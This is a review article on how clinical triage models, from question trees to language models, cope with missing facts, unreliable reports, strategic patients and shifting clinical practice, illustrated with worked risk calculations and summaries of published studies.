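# Robustness of clinical triage models to unpredictable patient and clinician behaviour

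## What triage models do and what they assume about their inputs

Triage is the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care, and a triage model is software that does part of this sorting. It takes in facts about a patient and returns an urgency level, a probability of some bad outcome, or a disposition, which is a recommended action such as staying at home, seeing a doctor within two days or going to an emergency department now. A model under-triages when it assigns less urgency than the case requires and over-triages when it assigns more. Developers mostly build and test these models on complete, orderly data, but real patients forget things, callers panic and nurses type up their notes late. A model is robust to the extent that its answers stay sound when that happens.

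### Where triage happens

Before any care begins, a person at home can type symptoms into an app or chatbot, or ring an advice line. Nobody examines them, and usually nobody measures anything, so the advice depends on what they choose to report.

Whoever triages an emergency call decides which vehicle to send and how fast. *A new Bayesian method for the estimation of emergency nurses’ thresholds* (Vicovaro, Mignemi and colleagues, 2025) describes the system in Venice, where nurses code each call white, green, yellow or red, and the vehicle travels as an emergency only for yellow or red. The 15 recorded calls in the paper's experiment lasted about a minute and a half on average, which leaves little time to work out what is wrong with a patient the nurse cannot see.

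A nurse at the emergency department desk can look at the patient, take a pulse, and check again later. A patient who is triaged wrongly at home may never come in, while a mistake at the desk usually means a longer wait.

### The Emergency Severity Index

Triage nurses generally use a five-level scale. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) describes the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which 94% of American emergency departments use. Its levels run from 1, the most urgent, to 5, and the nurse assigns one by making four decisions in a fixed order.

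- **Decision A.** Does the patient need a lifesaving intervention immediately, such as help with breathing? If so, the level is 1.
- **Decision B.** Is the patient at high risk of deteriorating, newly confused or lethargic, or in severe pain or distress? If so, the level is 2.
- **Decision C.** How many different types of resource will the patient need? Any number of blood tests counts as one type and an X-ray as another, while tablets and crutches count for nothing. No resources means level 5, one means level 4, and two or more mean level 3.
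- **Decision D.** Are the vital signs dangerous? In an adult, a heart rate above 100, a respiratory rate above 20 or an oxygen saturation below 92% obliges the nurse to consider a higher level.

Much of this is forecasting. At decision C the nurse guesses which tests a doctor will order, and at decision B the nurse assesses severe pain from the patient's report and direct observation. Software that aims to reproduce ESI levels has to reproduce those guesses.

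Other countries have their own five-level scales, including the Australasian Triage Scale, the Canadian Triage and Acuity Scale, the Manchester Triage System and the Korean Triage and Acuity Scale. Unlike the ESI, these set a target waiting time for each level. Under the Korean scale, for example, a level 2 patient should receive care within 10 minutes and a level 3 patient within 30.

### Three families of model

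The oldest triage models are question trees. Experts write a fixed set of questions, and each answer determines the next question until the path ends in an urgency level. Emergency dispatchers in several countries use protocols of this kind, such as the Advanced Medical Priority Dispatch System and NHS Pathways. A tree requires a definite answer to each question it reaches. A wrong answer near the top leads down the wrong branch, and symptoms that no question covers can't affect the result.

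Statistical models take a row of numbers and codes instead. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Emergency Department Triage*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained two typical models on records of 133,198 visits to a Korean hospital. The inputs were age, sex, blood pressure, heart rate, respiratory rate, temperature and a pain score, plus two quantities that the researchers calculated from the others. One model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The other, XGBoost, builds its trees in sequence so that each corrects the errors of those before it. Other teams add the main complaint as a code, past diagnoses or the mode of arrival. Mohamed, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 studies in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, and the inputs ranged from five basic measurements to about 155 variables.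 Every cell in the row needs a value or a rule for handling a missing one.

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, accept free text, such as a nurse's note or a message from someone at home. A hospital can train one further on its own records. *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez et al., 2025) did this with a 12-billion-parameter model and triage records from Bordeaux University Hospital. People can also ask a general-purpose chatbot that has not been trained specifically for triage. Free text lets patients answer without choosing from fixed options, but it does not show which information is missing. If a note does not mention breathlessness, the patient may have had none, or nobody may have asked.

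### From sensation to action

A triage model handles only one part of the long process that leads from a patient's symptoms to a decision. For example, a 71-year-old woman with diabetes might wake at five in the morning with pressure under her breastbone, nausea and a cold sweat.

She minimises her symptoms, telling her daughter they are indigestion because she has had it before and does not want a fuss. She does not mention the sweat, although it is a red flag, a sign that points to a dangerous condition and changes the disposition. Another patient, who once waited seven hours with a broken wrist, might exaggerate and rate a moderate ache ten out of ten. Either habit can change a model's output substantially, because pain score was the strongest single predictor in the Korean study and the software received the score without the nurse's observation of the patient's face.

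The daughter rings for an ambulance and the call handler asks about chest pain. "No," she says, "more a sort of pressure." She does not know which tablets her mother takes. In some of the Venice recordings, the caller was too upset to cooperate or did not know the situation, and some had loud background noise.

A nurse's measurements at the hospital can be wrong, as when a cold finger spoils an oxygen reading. Even a correct reading can mislead. Beta-blockers slow the heart, so a patient who takes one can have a normal pulse of 84 despite being seriously ill. The ESI handbook warns of this problem in older patients and tells nurses to take medication into account when they interpret vital signs. A model can do the same only if medication is among its inputs.

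On a busy night, a nurse may enter the measurements in the record half an hour late, copy the respiratory rate from the previous entry and skip the temperature. Song and colleagues prepared their data in a common way, removing impossible values such as a heart rate above 300 and filling gaps with the median. This filter does not catch a pulse of 48 typed as 84. Filling a missing blood pressure with the median also suggests, without evidence, that the patient's blood pressure is normal.

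The model produces its output, say level 3, only at this point, and somebody still has to act on it. A nurse may overrule it, rightly or wrongly. A patient whose app advises her to go to hospital at once may decide to wait until daylight. Departments also adjust the result to suit their circumstances. For example, the handbook reports colleagues pressing triage nurses to downgrade patients because the department is full.

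Most published evaluations cover only the step from the stored record to the model's output. All 14 studies in the review by Mohamed and colleagues were retrospective, meaning the researchers ran their models on old records. Such studies can show how well a model handles recorded information, but not what a patient failed to mention or whether they would have taken the advice.

### Counting the errors

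A triage model's sensitivity is the share of critically ill patients it flags, and its specificity is the share of all other patients it does not flag. Suppose 10,000 people visit a department and 200 of them are critically ill. A model with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80% flags 180 of the 200 and misses 20. It also flags a fifth of the other 9,800, which makes 1,960 false alarms, or about eleven for every critically ill patient it flags.

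If poor inputs reduce sensitivity to 80%, the misses double from 20 to 40. Overall accuracy, the share of all patients whom the model classifies correctly, falls only from 80.2% to 80.0%, so anyone monitoring accuracy alone would not notice the problem.

Researchers most often report a different measure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen urgent case above a randomly chosen non-urgent one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect ranking. Mohamed and colleagues found values between 0.642 and 0.991, for outcomes as different as a short stay and death within two days. A model with a high AUROC can still miss many urgent patients, because the AUROC measures only ranking, and the number of misses also depends on the referral threshold, the estimated probability above which a patient goes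 to emergency care. *From Conventional to Intelligent Triage* (Bala, Abdelrahman and colleagues, 2026) includes a model for predicting admission to neurological intensive care that had an AUROC of 0.93 but a sensitivity of 58% at a specificity of 99%. In the invented department, those rates would give 98 false alarms and 84 missed patients.

### How well nurses do it

Models should not have to be perfect, since nurses are not perfect either. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) is the largest measurement of nurses' triage performance, covering 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Californian emergency departments between 2016 and 2020. Triage was judged by what later happened to each patient. For example, a level 3 patient who went on to need a critical intervention counted as under-triaged, and a level 2 or 3 patient who used fewer than two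 types of resource counted as over-triaged. By these rules, nurses under-triaged 3.3% of visits and over-triaged 28.9%, a total of 32.2%. Assignment to level 1 or 2 identified patients who needed one of the more critical interventions with a sensitivity of 65.9% and a specificity of 83.4%. At that sensitivity, nurses in the invented department would miss 68 of the 200 patients who needed one.

This test is harsh because it judges triage in hindsight, so a patient who looked well at the desk and collapsed two hours later still counts as the nurse's error. The researchers judged only about a third of the under-triage to be clinically meaningful. The data also predate the current version 5 of the scale. *Diagnostic test accuracy of the Emergency Severity Index* (Wandl, Kellerer and colleagues, 2025) pooled 27 smaller studies and found a higher sensitivity, about 82% for both early death and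 admission to intensive care, though individual studies ranged from 46% to 100%. Part of the gap between the two papers probably comes from what each counted as critical, since there is no generally accepted standard for urgency.

Agreement between nurses is usually measured by kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Nissen, Kirkegaard and colleagues (2013), in *Inter-rater agreement of the triagesystem RETTS-HEV*, had two nurses independently assess the same 146 patients in a Danish department and found a kappa of 0.60. On the Venice calls, the average between pairs of nurses was 0.47. Nurses can also agree with each other and still be wrong. Jordi, Grossmann and colleagues (2015), in *Nurses’ accuracy and self-perceived ability using the Emergency Severity Index triage tool*, gave 30 written cases to 69 Swiss triage nurses. Agreement was good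 (0.78 on a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha), but only 59.6% of the answers matched the handbook's. All but one of the nurses gave the wrong answer for a patient with chronic lung disease, fever and shortness of breath.

The Swiss nurses rated urgency too low more often than too high (26.8% of answers against 13.6%), while the Californian nurses overwhelmingly erred by rating it too high. This difference may be due less to the nurses than to the standards used to judge them, which were an answer key in the Swiss study and the care patients later received in the Californian one.

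### Labels taken from nurses

To train or score a model, researchers need a reference label for each patient, which is the triage level or outcome they treat as correct. The easiest label to obtain is the level the nurse recorded. Song and colleagues used the level assigned on arrival and report that their random forest under-triaged 21.7% of patients, meaning that it gave them a lower urgency than staff had. Such a case counts as the model's error even if the nurse was over-cautious and the model was right.

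Inconsistency among nurses also affects the model. Some of it is close to random. Similar patients receive a 2 from one nurse and a 3 from another, and a model trained on both learns something in between. This blurs the line between levels and limits how well any model can score. The rest is systematic, and more data will not remove it. Vicovaro and colleagues estimated the severity threshold at which each of their 21 nurses moves from green to yellow. Nurses with higher thresholds in the experiment had also given out more white and green codes in a year of real calls (a correlation of 0.58). Two nurses can therefore judge a call equally severe and still label it differently. Similarly, if a department habitually downgrades patients when it is crowded, a model trained on its data will learn to do the same, though its inputs may not include how crowded the department was.

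To study what a model inherits from recorded triage decisions, Guerra-Adames and colleagues trained a language model to copy them, then changed only the patient's sex in each record and compared the two predictions. The female version was 1.1 percentage points more likely than the male version to receive the less urgent level in Bordeaux, and 2.2 points more likely in an American dataset. These effects are small, and the researchers do not claim that they prove bias at the bedside. The model's agreement with the recorded levels, a weighted kappa of 0.718, was within the range of 0.61 to 0.81 that earlier studies report between human experts. This agreement does not show how often the model or the nurses chose the correct level.

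Patients can instead be labelled by what happened to them. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* scores a language model against both nurse consensus and the later clinical course, and treats both as proxies. Outcomes can misrepresent how urgent a case was because treatment changes them. A diabetic who arrives unresponsive with very low blood sugar is clearly level 1. If given glucose in time, the same patient may go home that day, and a label based on admission would wrongly mark the visit as non-urgent. The dispute about ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health chatbot, also involves disagreement over who sets the right answer, with critics contesting the labels.

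## Why missing facts and changing behaviour mislead a model

A triage model with perfect reference labels can still go wrong because some facts are never recorded and people change their habits, sometimes in response to the model. An invented headache service illustrates most of the theory.

### Silence is not denial

Suppose 1% of the people who consult the service about a headache have a bleed around the brain. The red flag is sudden onset, meaning pain that peaks within seconds. It occurs in 90% of bleeds and 10% of other headaches, and half of the people whose pain began this way mention it without being asked.

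Out of 100,000 patients, 1,000 have a bleed. If a nurse asks everyone about sudden onset and everyone answers truthfully, 100 patients with a bleed and 89,100 without one say no, so the risk of a bleed after a denial is 0.11%. If nobody asks, the patients who don't mention sudden onset include everyone who would have said no, plus 450 with a bleed and 4,950 without one who had the symptom but didn't report it. That makes 550 bleeds among 94,600 patients, a risk of 0.58%, about five times the risk after a denial.

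Bayes' rule gives the result for any level of talkativeness. If *m* is the share of patients with sudden onset who mention it unprompted, then:

risk after silence = 0.01 × (1 − 0.9*m*) ÷ [0.01 × (1 − 0.9*m*) + 0.99 × (1 − 0.1*m*)]

When *m* is 1, everyone with the symptom reports it, so a patient who doesn't mention it has the same 0.11% risk as one who denies it. The risk stays at 1% when *m* is 0, because not mentioning the symptom then provides no information. The correct answer therefore depends on *m*, which is not in the patient's record.

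Software still has to handle the empty cell. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) describes two conventions from database research. Under the closed-world assumption, a missing fact counts as false, and under the open-world assumption, it remains unknown. A developer who fills each gap with the most common value, much as Song and colleagues filled theirs with the median, implicitly adopts the closed-world assumption. Most headaches do not start suddenly, so the software enters "no" and the model returns 0.11% for a patient whose risk is 0.58%. Ignoring the question gives 1%, which is too high.

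Statisticians sort missing data into three classes according to what makes a value go missing. Write *R* for the pattern of gaps.

- Data are missing completely at random when P(*R* | observed values, missing values) = P(*R*). A thermometer's battery dies, for example. The remaining patients are still a fair sample, only a smaller one.
- Data are missing at random when P(*R* | observed values, missing values) = P(*R* | observed values). Nurses might skip the temperature more often in young adults. If the gap says nothing more about temperature among patients of the same age, a model that knows the age can correct for it.
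- Data are missing not at random when the chance of a gap depends on the missing value itself, even after allowing for everything observed. Heavy drinkers may leave the question about alcohol blank more often than other people do.

The headache service's data on sudden onset are missing not at random, because patients without it never mention it, while half of those with it do. When a patient doesn't mention sudden onset, it is therefore less likely to be present. This is called informative missingness, where the absence of a value carries information about the patient or the care given. Staff create such gaps too, as when a nurse skips the blood pressure because the patient looks well. Researchers generally can't tell from the records alone whether data are missing at random or not at random, because they would need the missing values to check. They have to go back and ask some of the patients,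 or make an assumption.

### The referral threshold

Whether the difference between 0.11% and 0.58% matters depends on the cost ratio *r*, which is the number of unnecessary referrals that are as bad as one missed emergency. Let an unnecessary referral cost 1 and a missed emergency cost *r*. If the probability of an emergency is *p*, sending the patient home costs *p* × *r* on average and referring the patient costs 1 − *p*. Referral is the cheaper choice when *pr* is greater than 1 − *p*, which rearranges to:

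*p* > 1 ÷ (1 + *r*)

*An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton, 2013) derives the same threshold, *C* ÷ (*C* + *B*), for any yes-or-no decision under uncertainty. *C* is the cost of acting unnecessarily, and *B* is the benefit of acting when needed. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) applies this threshold to emergency triage, where a benefit ten times the cost means referring anyone whose risk exceeds one in eleven.

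At a ratio of 300, the threshold is 1 in 301, or 0.33%. The silent patient's risk is above the threshold, so they should go to hospital, while the patient who denied sudden onset is below it and can stay at home. A record that contains only "headache since yesterday" could belong to either patient.

| What the service knows about sudden onset | Risk of a bleed | Referral is right when *r* is above |
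|---|---|---|
| The patient reports it | 8.3% | 11 |
| Nobody asked and the patient did not mention it | 0.58% | 171 |
| The patient denies it | 0.11% | 891 |

At any ratio between 171 and 891, a model that treats a patient's silence as a denial sends home people it should refer. Outside that range, the mistake does not change the disposition, but the probability is still wrong.

There is no medically correct value for the ratio *r*. Yamin and colleagues point out that the right trade-off may reasonably differ between a crowded city hospital, a remote clinic and an anxious parent at midnight. A high ratio also requires very accurate probabilities. An error of a quarter of a percentage point hardly matters for a patient whose risk is 30%, but in the headache service it can change who is sent to hospital.

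### What a question is worth

At a ratio of 300 it is better to refer all 94,600 silent patients than to send them all home, but it is better still to ask them. Referring everyone costs 94,050 unnecessary referrals. If a nurse asks about onset instead, 5,400 patients say yes and go to hospital, 4,950 of them unnecessarily. The other 89,200 stay at home, including 100 with a bleed, which at 300 each costs as much as 30,000 unnecessary referrals. The total falls to 34,950. The general rule is:

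value of a question = expected cost of the best decision without the answer − expected cost of the best decision with it

Here, asking a patient has a benefit equal to avoiding about 0.62 of an unnecessary referral, which is well worth a few seconds of a nurse's time.

Heckerman and colleagues show that a question has no value if every possible answer leads to the same decision. At a ratio of 10, the threshold is 9.1%, so even a patient who reports sudden onset, with a risk of 8.3%, would stay at home. At a ratio of 1,000, even a patient who denies sudden onset would go to hospital. In both cases, asking about onset is pointless if it is the only question. Dishonest or confused answers also make a question less valuable. If half of the silent patients who had sudden onset denied it when the nurse asked, the risk after a denial would be 0.35%. That is above the threshold for a ratio of 300,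 so the service would have to refer everyone, whatever they answered.

The arithmetic changes when the nurse can ask more than one question. Suppose that neck stiffness occurs in 40% of bleeds and 5% of other headaches, regardless of how the pain began, and that nobody mentions it unprompted. At a ratio of 10, a silent patient who is asked only about neck stiffness and says yes has a risk of 4.5%, and one who is asked only about sudden onset and says yes has a risk of 8.3%. Neither answer alone justifies referral, but a patient who says yes to both has a risk of 42%. Asking both questions would find 180 of the 550 bleeds and lead to about 250 unnecessary referrals, but software that looks only one question ahead would assign no value to either question and stop. Heckerman and colleagues call this kind of analysis myopic and propose valuing groups of questions before stopping.

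Always choosing the most informative question can fail for a similar reason. One swollen leg suggests a blood clot, whereas two swollen legs or two normal ones suggest it much less. Suppose equal numbers of patients have neither leg swollen, both, only the left and only the right. Learning whether the left leg is swollen leaves the chance of one-sided swelling at one half, so the question appears worthless, and so does the question about the right leg. The two answers together show whether the swelling is one-sided, but software that ranks questions one by one would put both last.

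Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, note that this one-at-a-time approach, called greedy selection, has no performance guarantee in general. They also prove that finding the best set of questions can be intractable even in simple models where other calculations are quick, so a triage service can't rely on searching every combination. However, *BALAR* (2026) proves that if answers are independent of each other once the true condition is known, greedy selection obtains at least 63% of the information in the best fixed set of the same size. In a test on synthetic data, *Project Hermes* (2026) reports that greedy selection obtained 94% of the information that planning three questions ahead would yield, in one or two seconds instead of more than thirty.

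Those percentages measure information gain, the average reduction in uncertainty about the patient's condition, not how useful a question is for triage. A question may distinguish migraine from tension headache very well without changing where the patient is sent for care.

### When behaviour shifts the data

So far, we have assumed that half of patients with sudden onset mention it. Suppose instead that developers trained the model on an unhurried telephone line, where nine in ten did. Patients who didn't mention sudden onset had a 0.21% risk of a bleed, which is below the threshold for a ratio of 300, so the model correctly learned to advise them to stay at home. The service then moves to a chat window, where only half of patients with sudden onset mention it. The risk among those who don't mention it is now 0.58%, but the model still estimates 0.21% and advises all 94,600 of them to stay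 at home, including 550 who have a bleed.

This is dataset shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use:

P(emergency | record) in training ≠ P(emergency | record) in use

Bleeds are as common as before and still cause the same symptoms. The only change is in what people choose to type, and checking individual entries would not reveal it.

Changes in clinicians' behaviour can also make a learned association unreliable. In a hypothetical department with 10,000 patients, 500 are seriously ill, and doctors order a particular blood test for 400 of those 500 and for 950 of the others. A model given only whether the test was ordered learns to predict a 30% risk for patients with an order and 1.2% for those without. If the department then starts testing everybody on arrival, every record contains an order, and the model puts all 10,000 patients at 30% when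 their average risk is 5%. If a shortage of test kits instead halves the number of orders in each group, the risk among patients without an order rises to 3.2%, but the model still predicts 1.2%.

Patients may also change what they report because they know how the model works. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe this as a game between a Jury, who publishes a decision rule, and a Contestant, who may alter his data before the rule applies to him. The Jury wants to classify people correctly according to their original data. The Contestant wants acceptance without paying too much for the alteration. If his true data are *x*, he submits whichever version *y* gives the largest value of:

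*f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*)

Here *f*(*y*) is +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, and *c* is the cost of changing *x* into *y*. Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so the person changes his data only if that gets him accepted at a cost below 2.

Suppose a department gives faster care to patients who rate their pain at 8 or more out of ten. Each point of exaggeration adds awkwardness and the risk of needless tests, so patients will exaggerate by two points to get faster care, but not by three. Patients with true scores of 6 and 7 therefore claim an 8 and join the fast queue, while those with a true score of 5 answer honestly. If the department raises the cut-off to 10, patients with true scores of 8 or 9 exaggerate to reach it and those with a 7 do not, so the queue again contains the right people. But a stoical patient who truthfully answers 8 loses her place. *The Role of Randomness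 and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) identifies the same burden in general form, since guarding against gaming can force people who fully qualify to make an extra effort.

Keeping the rule secret is at best a partial remedy. Hardt and colleagues note that rules leak and that outsiders can infer them from results. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) models people who estimate the rule from cases they can observe. Patients do something similar when they remember which answer got them an ambulance last time.

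Hardt and colleagues name health among the fields where people may game a classifier, but they tested their method on spam from a Brazilian social network, which doesn't show how often gaming happens in triage. Their Contestant knows the rule exactly and always wants the same result, whereas most patients have never seen the rule and many want to know whether they are in danger. Some patients who dread hospital would also play down their symptoms until the app recommends staying at home. The same formula describes this if staying at home counts as acceptance.

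### When advice changes the outcome

*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) treats strategic classification as one case of performative prediction, a broader problem in which a model's predictions affect the data later used to judge it. In triage this can happen even if every patient answers honestly, because staff act on the model's advice.

Suppose a model flags 1,000 patients whose average risk of deteriorating is 30%. Left alone, 300 of them would deteriorate. Staff treat all of them early, the treatment prevents half of the bad outcomes, and only 150 deteriorate. In general:

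observed rate = *p* × (1 − *a* × *e*)

where *p* is the risk without treatment, *a* is the share of flagged patients whom staff treat, and *e* is the share of bad outcomes that treatment prevents. Here the observed rate is 15%. An auditor who compares it with the predicted 30% would conclude that the model was half as right as it claimed. If staff had ignored every flag, *a* would be 0, the observed rate would be 30% and the model would look perfect, having helped nobody.

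Retraining on these records makes things worse. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 patients have a 20% risk of deteriorating and the other 500 have a 40% risk. After treatment, their recorded rates are 10% and 20%. If the department flags everyone above 15%, the retrained model no longer flags the first group. Staff stop treating them early, and 100 of them deteriorate the next year instead of 50. Retraining on those outcomes would restore the flags, and the cycle could repeat indefinitely even though the patients' underlying risk never changed.

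Developers can try to avoid this by recording who received treatment and estimating what would have happened without it. They need comparable untreated patients to make that estimate, and a department that treats everyone it flags has none.

The distortion can also make the model look more accurate than it is. If the reference label is admission to hospital and doctors admit 600 of the 1,000 flagged patients because of the flag, the model appears correct for 60% of them, though only 300 would have deteriorated. If an app wrongly reassures someone at home, that person may go to a different hospital or to none, so the app's developer has no record of the bad outcome and may count the case as a success.

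### Are language models trained to notice what is missing?

The free text that language models read has no empty cell to mark a missing fact, as a table would. Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, argue that this makes such models unsafe for triage without a clinician. The paper is an opinion piece, and eight of its thirteen authors list the company Atman Labs among their affiliations.

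They call the missing skill "reasoning from silence", which means recognising that a patient may not have mentioned a symptom because nobody asked about it. In their example, a 41-year-old woman tells a consumer triage tool that her headache started the day before. She doesn't say that it peaked within seconds as she lifted a suitcase, or that it was the worst of her life. The tool interprets what she does say correctly, but it doesn't ask about these details. It suggests tension headache or migraine, includes a bleed among the possibilities when prompted, and assigns her to routine follow-up.

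Sivanathan and colleagues trace the failure to the two main stages of training. Pretraining teaches a model to continue a text with the most probable next words, so it extends what is present. Alignment then adjusts the model towards answers that people prefer and find helpful. They argue that neither stage requires the model to represent facts that nobody has stated or to treat a missed catastrophe as worse than an unnecessary scan. In their view, clinicians with a sparse history consider more diagnoses, investigate more readily, and defer the decision until they have asked more questions. They cite simulated headache consultations in which language models became only slightly more willing to defer as the histories grew sparser.

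The threshold formula suggests a correction to part of this. The threshold depends only on the cost ratio, so a sparse history does not lower it. Instead, a sparse history leaves the patient's risk higher than a reassuring answer would have, and so more likely to exceed a threshold that was already low. The practical advice is often the same, but not always. At a ratio of 100 the threshold is 1%, so the silent headache patient, whose risk is 0.58%, should stay at home if nobody can question her further. Sivanathan and colleagues also accept that over-triage does harm, including crowded departments and cascades of investigation, and that a system that refers everyone has not learned to reason from silence.

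Their claim about the unequal seriousness of errors is the weaker one, because a model doesn't need to learn in training how much worse a missed emergency is than an unnecessary referral if someone can supply that ratio later. Yamin and colleagues found that capable models generally refer more patients when the prompt says missed emergencies are worse. However, the highest ratio they tried was 100 to 1, and in the headache example silence justifies referral only once the ratio reaches 171 to 1. They also gave each model a fixed written case, so the experiment did not test whether it would ask for a missing fact.

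The claim that models confuse an unmentioned fact with an absent one has better support. Min and colleagues built 2,500 pairs of test items in which the question and the listed facts were identical and only the description of the source changed. A typical question asks whether any paper at a conference had a certain phrase in its title. No listed title contains the phrase, and the list is either the official index of the whole conference, which justifies a "no", or the top 20 results of a keyword search, which does not. With no special instructions, the three models answered "no" in 37%, 41% and 76% of the items where the right answer was "unknown". They did worst when only the type of source implied that a list was partial, which they recognised at most a quarter of the time. A patient's opening message is also a partial list that nobody labels as incomplete.

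Explaining the rule to the models reduced the overall error but hardly helped with the implied cases. Telling one of them to answer "unknown" when in doubt cut its unjustified denials from 27% to 13%, but it also withheld 31% of justified denials, up from 13%. The models were relatively small and the items were not conversations with patients, so the results don't show how the largest systems would behave in triage.

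At least one medical model has now been trained to seek missing facts. *ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards good results over many attempts, to train a Google model on 57,000 generated cases. Some of the simulated patients withhold a decisive fact unless the model asks for it directly. For example, a woman with swollen lips says she takes "a blood pressure pill" and names it only when asked. The drug, lisinopril, is causing the swelling. Other cases hide the sudden onset of a brain bleed. The scoring also penalises some errors more than others, and critical failures can lose the model up to 3 points when the maximum score is 3. Training reduced the rate of missed red flags by 31% with deliberately difficult patients. Language models played those patients and graded the conversations, so the improvement may partly reflect skill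 at questioning other language models.

Other teams are working on the same skill. *PCQC* (2026) describes a method that uses the simulated patient's hidden facts to work out what the model would have learned from questions it never asked, and rewards its choice of question accordingly. The instructions to the model in *TrustMed-RL* (2026) state that "I don't know" means unknown, not negative. Sivanathan and colleagues partly anticipate such work by describing good questioning as a policy that developers must add deliberately.

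Adding it has so far solved only part of the problem. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues, 2026) used similar training for psychiatric interviews. When psychiatrists played the patients, the trained model took a median of 60 turns per consultation, compared with 8 for the original model. On 256 simulated presentations designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, it under-triaged 12.9% of acute risks, compared with 30.5% before training. But it still left out at least one critical question in 60.6% of a separate set of simulated interviews.

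## What hospital records show about missing data and changing practice

Researchers can test this theory with data from real patients by using hospital records, which contain what staff wrote down at the time and what happened afterwards. Several studies that predate current language models found that much of a model's accuracy can come from the clinicians it is supposed to help.

### Models that read the clinician

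A doctor who orders a blood test at three in the morning is probably worried about the patient. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data due to processes within the healthcare system*, studied 272 common laboratory tests in the records of all 669,452 patients whom two Boston hospitals treated in one year. For many tests, the timing of the order predicted survival better than the result did. A model trained on such records can score well by detecting which patients worried their doctors.

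*Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (2021) went further and left out test results. The researchers trained models on administrative data from 42.9 million admissions, starting with demographic data alone, then adding what was known at admission, and finally the first day's charges. A charge shows that someone ordered a scan but not what the scan found. With these charges included, the models came close to the published accuracy of models that used full medical records. The researchers warn that a model may simply learn to predict the next step clinicians are likely to take, which would give clinicians little new information.

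This matters most for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because a warning is useful only if it comes before treatment starts. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested the Epic Sepsis Model, which many American hospitals have in their record software, on data from about 77,000 adults at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of the hospitalisations. The model had an AUROC of 0.62 on predictions from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, but some of these came after clinicians had already recognised it. Excluding those late predictions lowered the AUROC to 0.47, slightly worse than chance. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* gives 53% for predictions from before anyone ordered a blood culture, apparently because the cut-off is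 different, but a model performing at either level would not help a nurse decide whom to see first.

University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) attributes the drop in accuracy to timing, since the most informative data may enter the record only after a clinician suspects sepsis. That is plausible, but patients are also less obviously ill several hours earlier, so even a model that ignored clinicians' behaviour would probably lose some accuracy. Epic replied that other organisations had used the model in different workflows and published on its benefits for patients.

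The reference label can also come too late. Many sepsis models are trained to predict sepsis onset as defined by Sepsis-3, which requires a rise of two points on an organ failure score. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* surveyed 153 clinicians, who read vignettes based on eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. A model that predicted the label four hours ahead would therefore send its alert three hours after these clinicians would have started antibiotics. However, all eight patients had sepsis, which may have made the clinicians quicker to treat than they would be on a ward.

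Emergency triage models often take the clinician's judgement as an explicit input. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, built a model that predicts at the triage desk whether a patient will be admitted. Its most useful input was the time since the patient's last admission, followed by the urgency category the nurse had just assigned. The model also took vital signs from the nurse's typed note, if the nurse had typed any. It used XGBoost, which sends patients with a missing value down whichever branch worked best in training. How the model treats missing values therefore depends on the habits of the nurses who wrote the training records.

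Researchers can measure how much a model relies on clinicians' testing habits. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes control analyses that estimate how much the pattern of testing contributes to the predictions, separately from the test results. The same check would suit triage models, whose inputs also depend on what staff choose to measure.

### Removing facts from children's records

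In *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) studied missing information by deleting it and rerunning the models. They used records of 353 visits to a children's hospital, each with an Emergency Severity Index level from the triage nurse. A language model condensed each record into a short vignette. The researchers then removed either the physical examination or the vital signs and asked three models for the level: GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model; Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model; and a version of Qwen that they had trained further on roughly 70,000 to 80,000 of the hospital's records.

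| Model and input | Disagreed with the nurse | Under-triaged | Rated a level 2 child as 3, 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, complete vignette | 57.0% | 7.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4o, no examination | 51.0% | 13.1% | 10.3% |
| GPT-4o, no vital signs | 48.4% | 11.4% | 8.3% |
| Qwen, complete vignette | 51.7% | 20.7% | 11.4% |
| Qwen, no examination | 53.4% | 21.3% | 13.1% |
| Qwen, no vital signs | 54.0% | 23.9% | 13.1% |
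| Further-trained Qwen, complete vignette | 25.9% | 13.4% | 6.3% |
| Further-trained Qwen, no examination | 29.0% | 14.5% | 6.5% |
| Further-trained Qwen, no vital signs | 29.8% | 15.9% | 6.8% |

GPT-4o appears to improve without the examination because it disagrees with the nurses less often. Disagreement falls because the model over-triages fewer children, 37.9% of all visits instead of 49.6%. However, the number of level 2 children it rates as less urgent rises from about 8 to about 36. A hospital that tracked only overall agreement would conclude that the examination was making the model worse.

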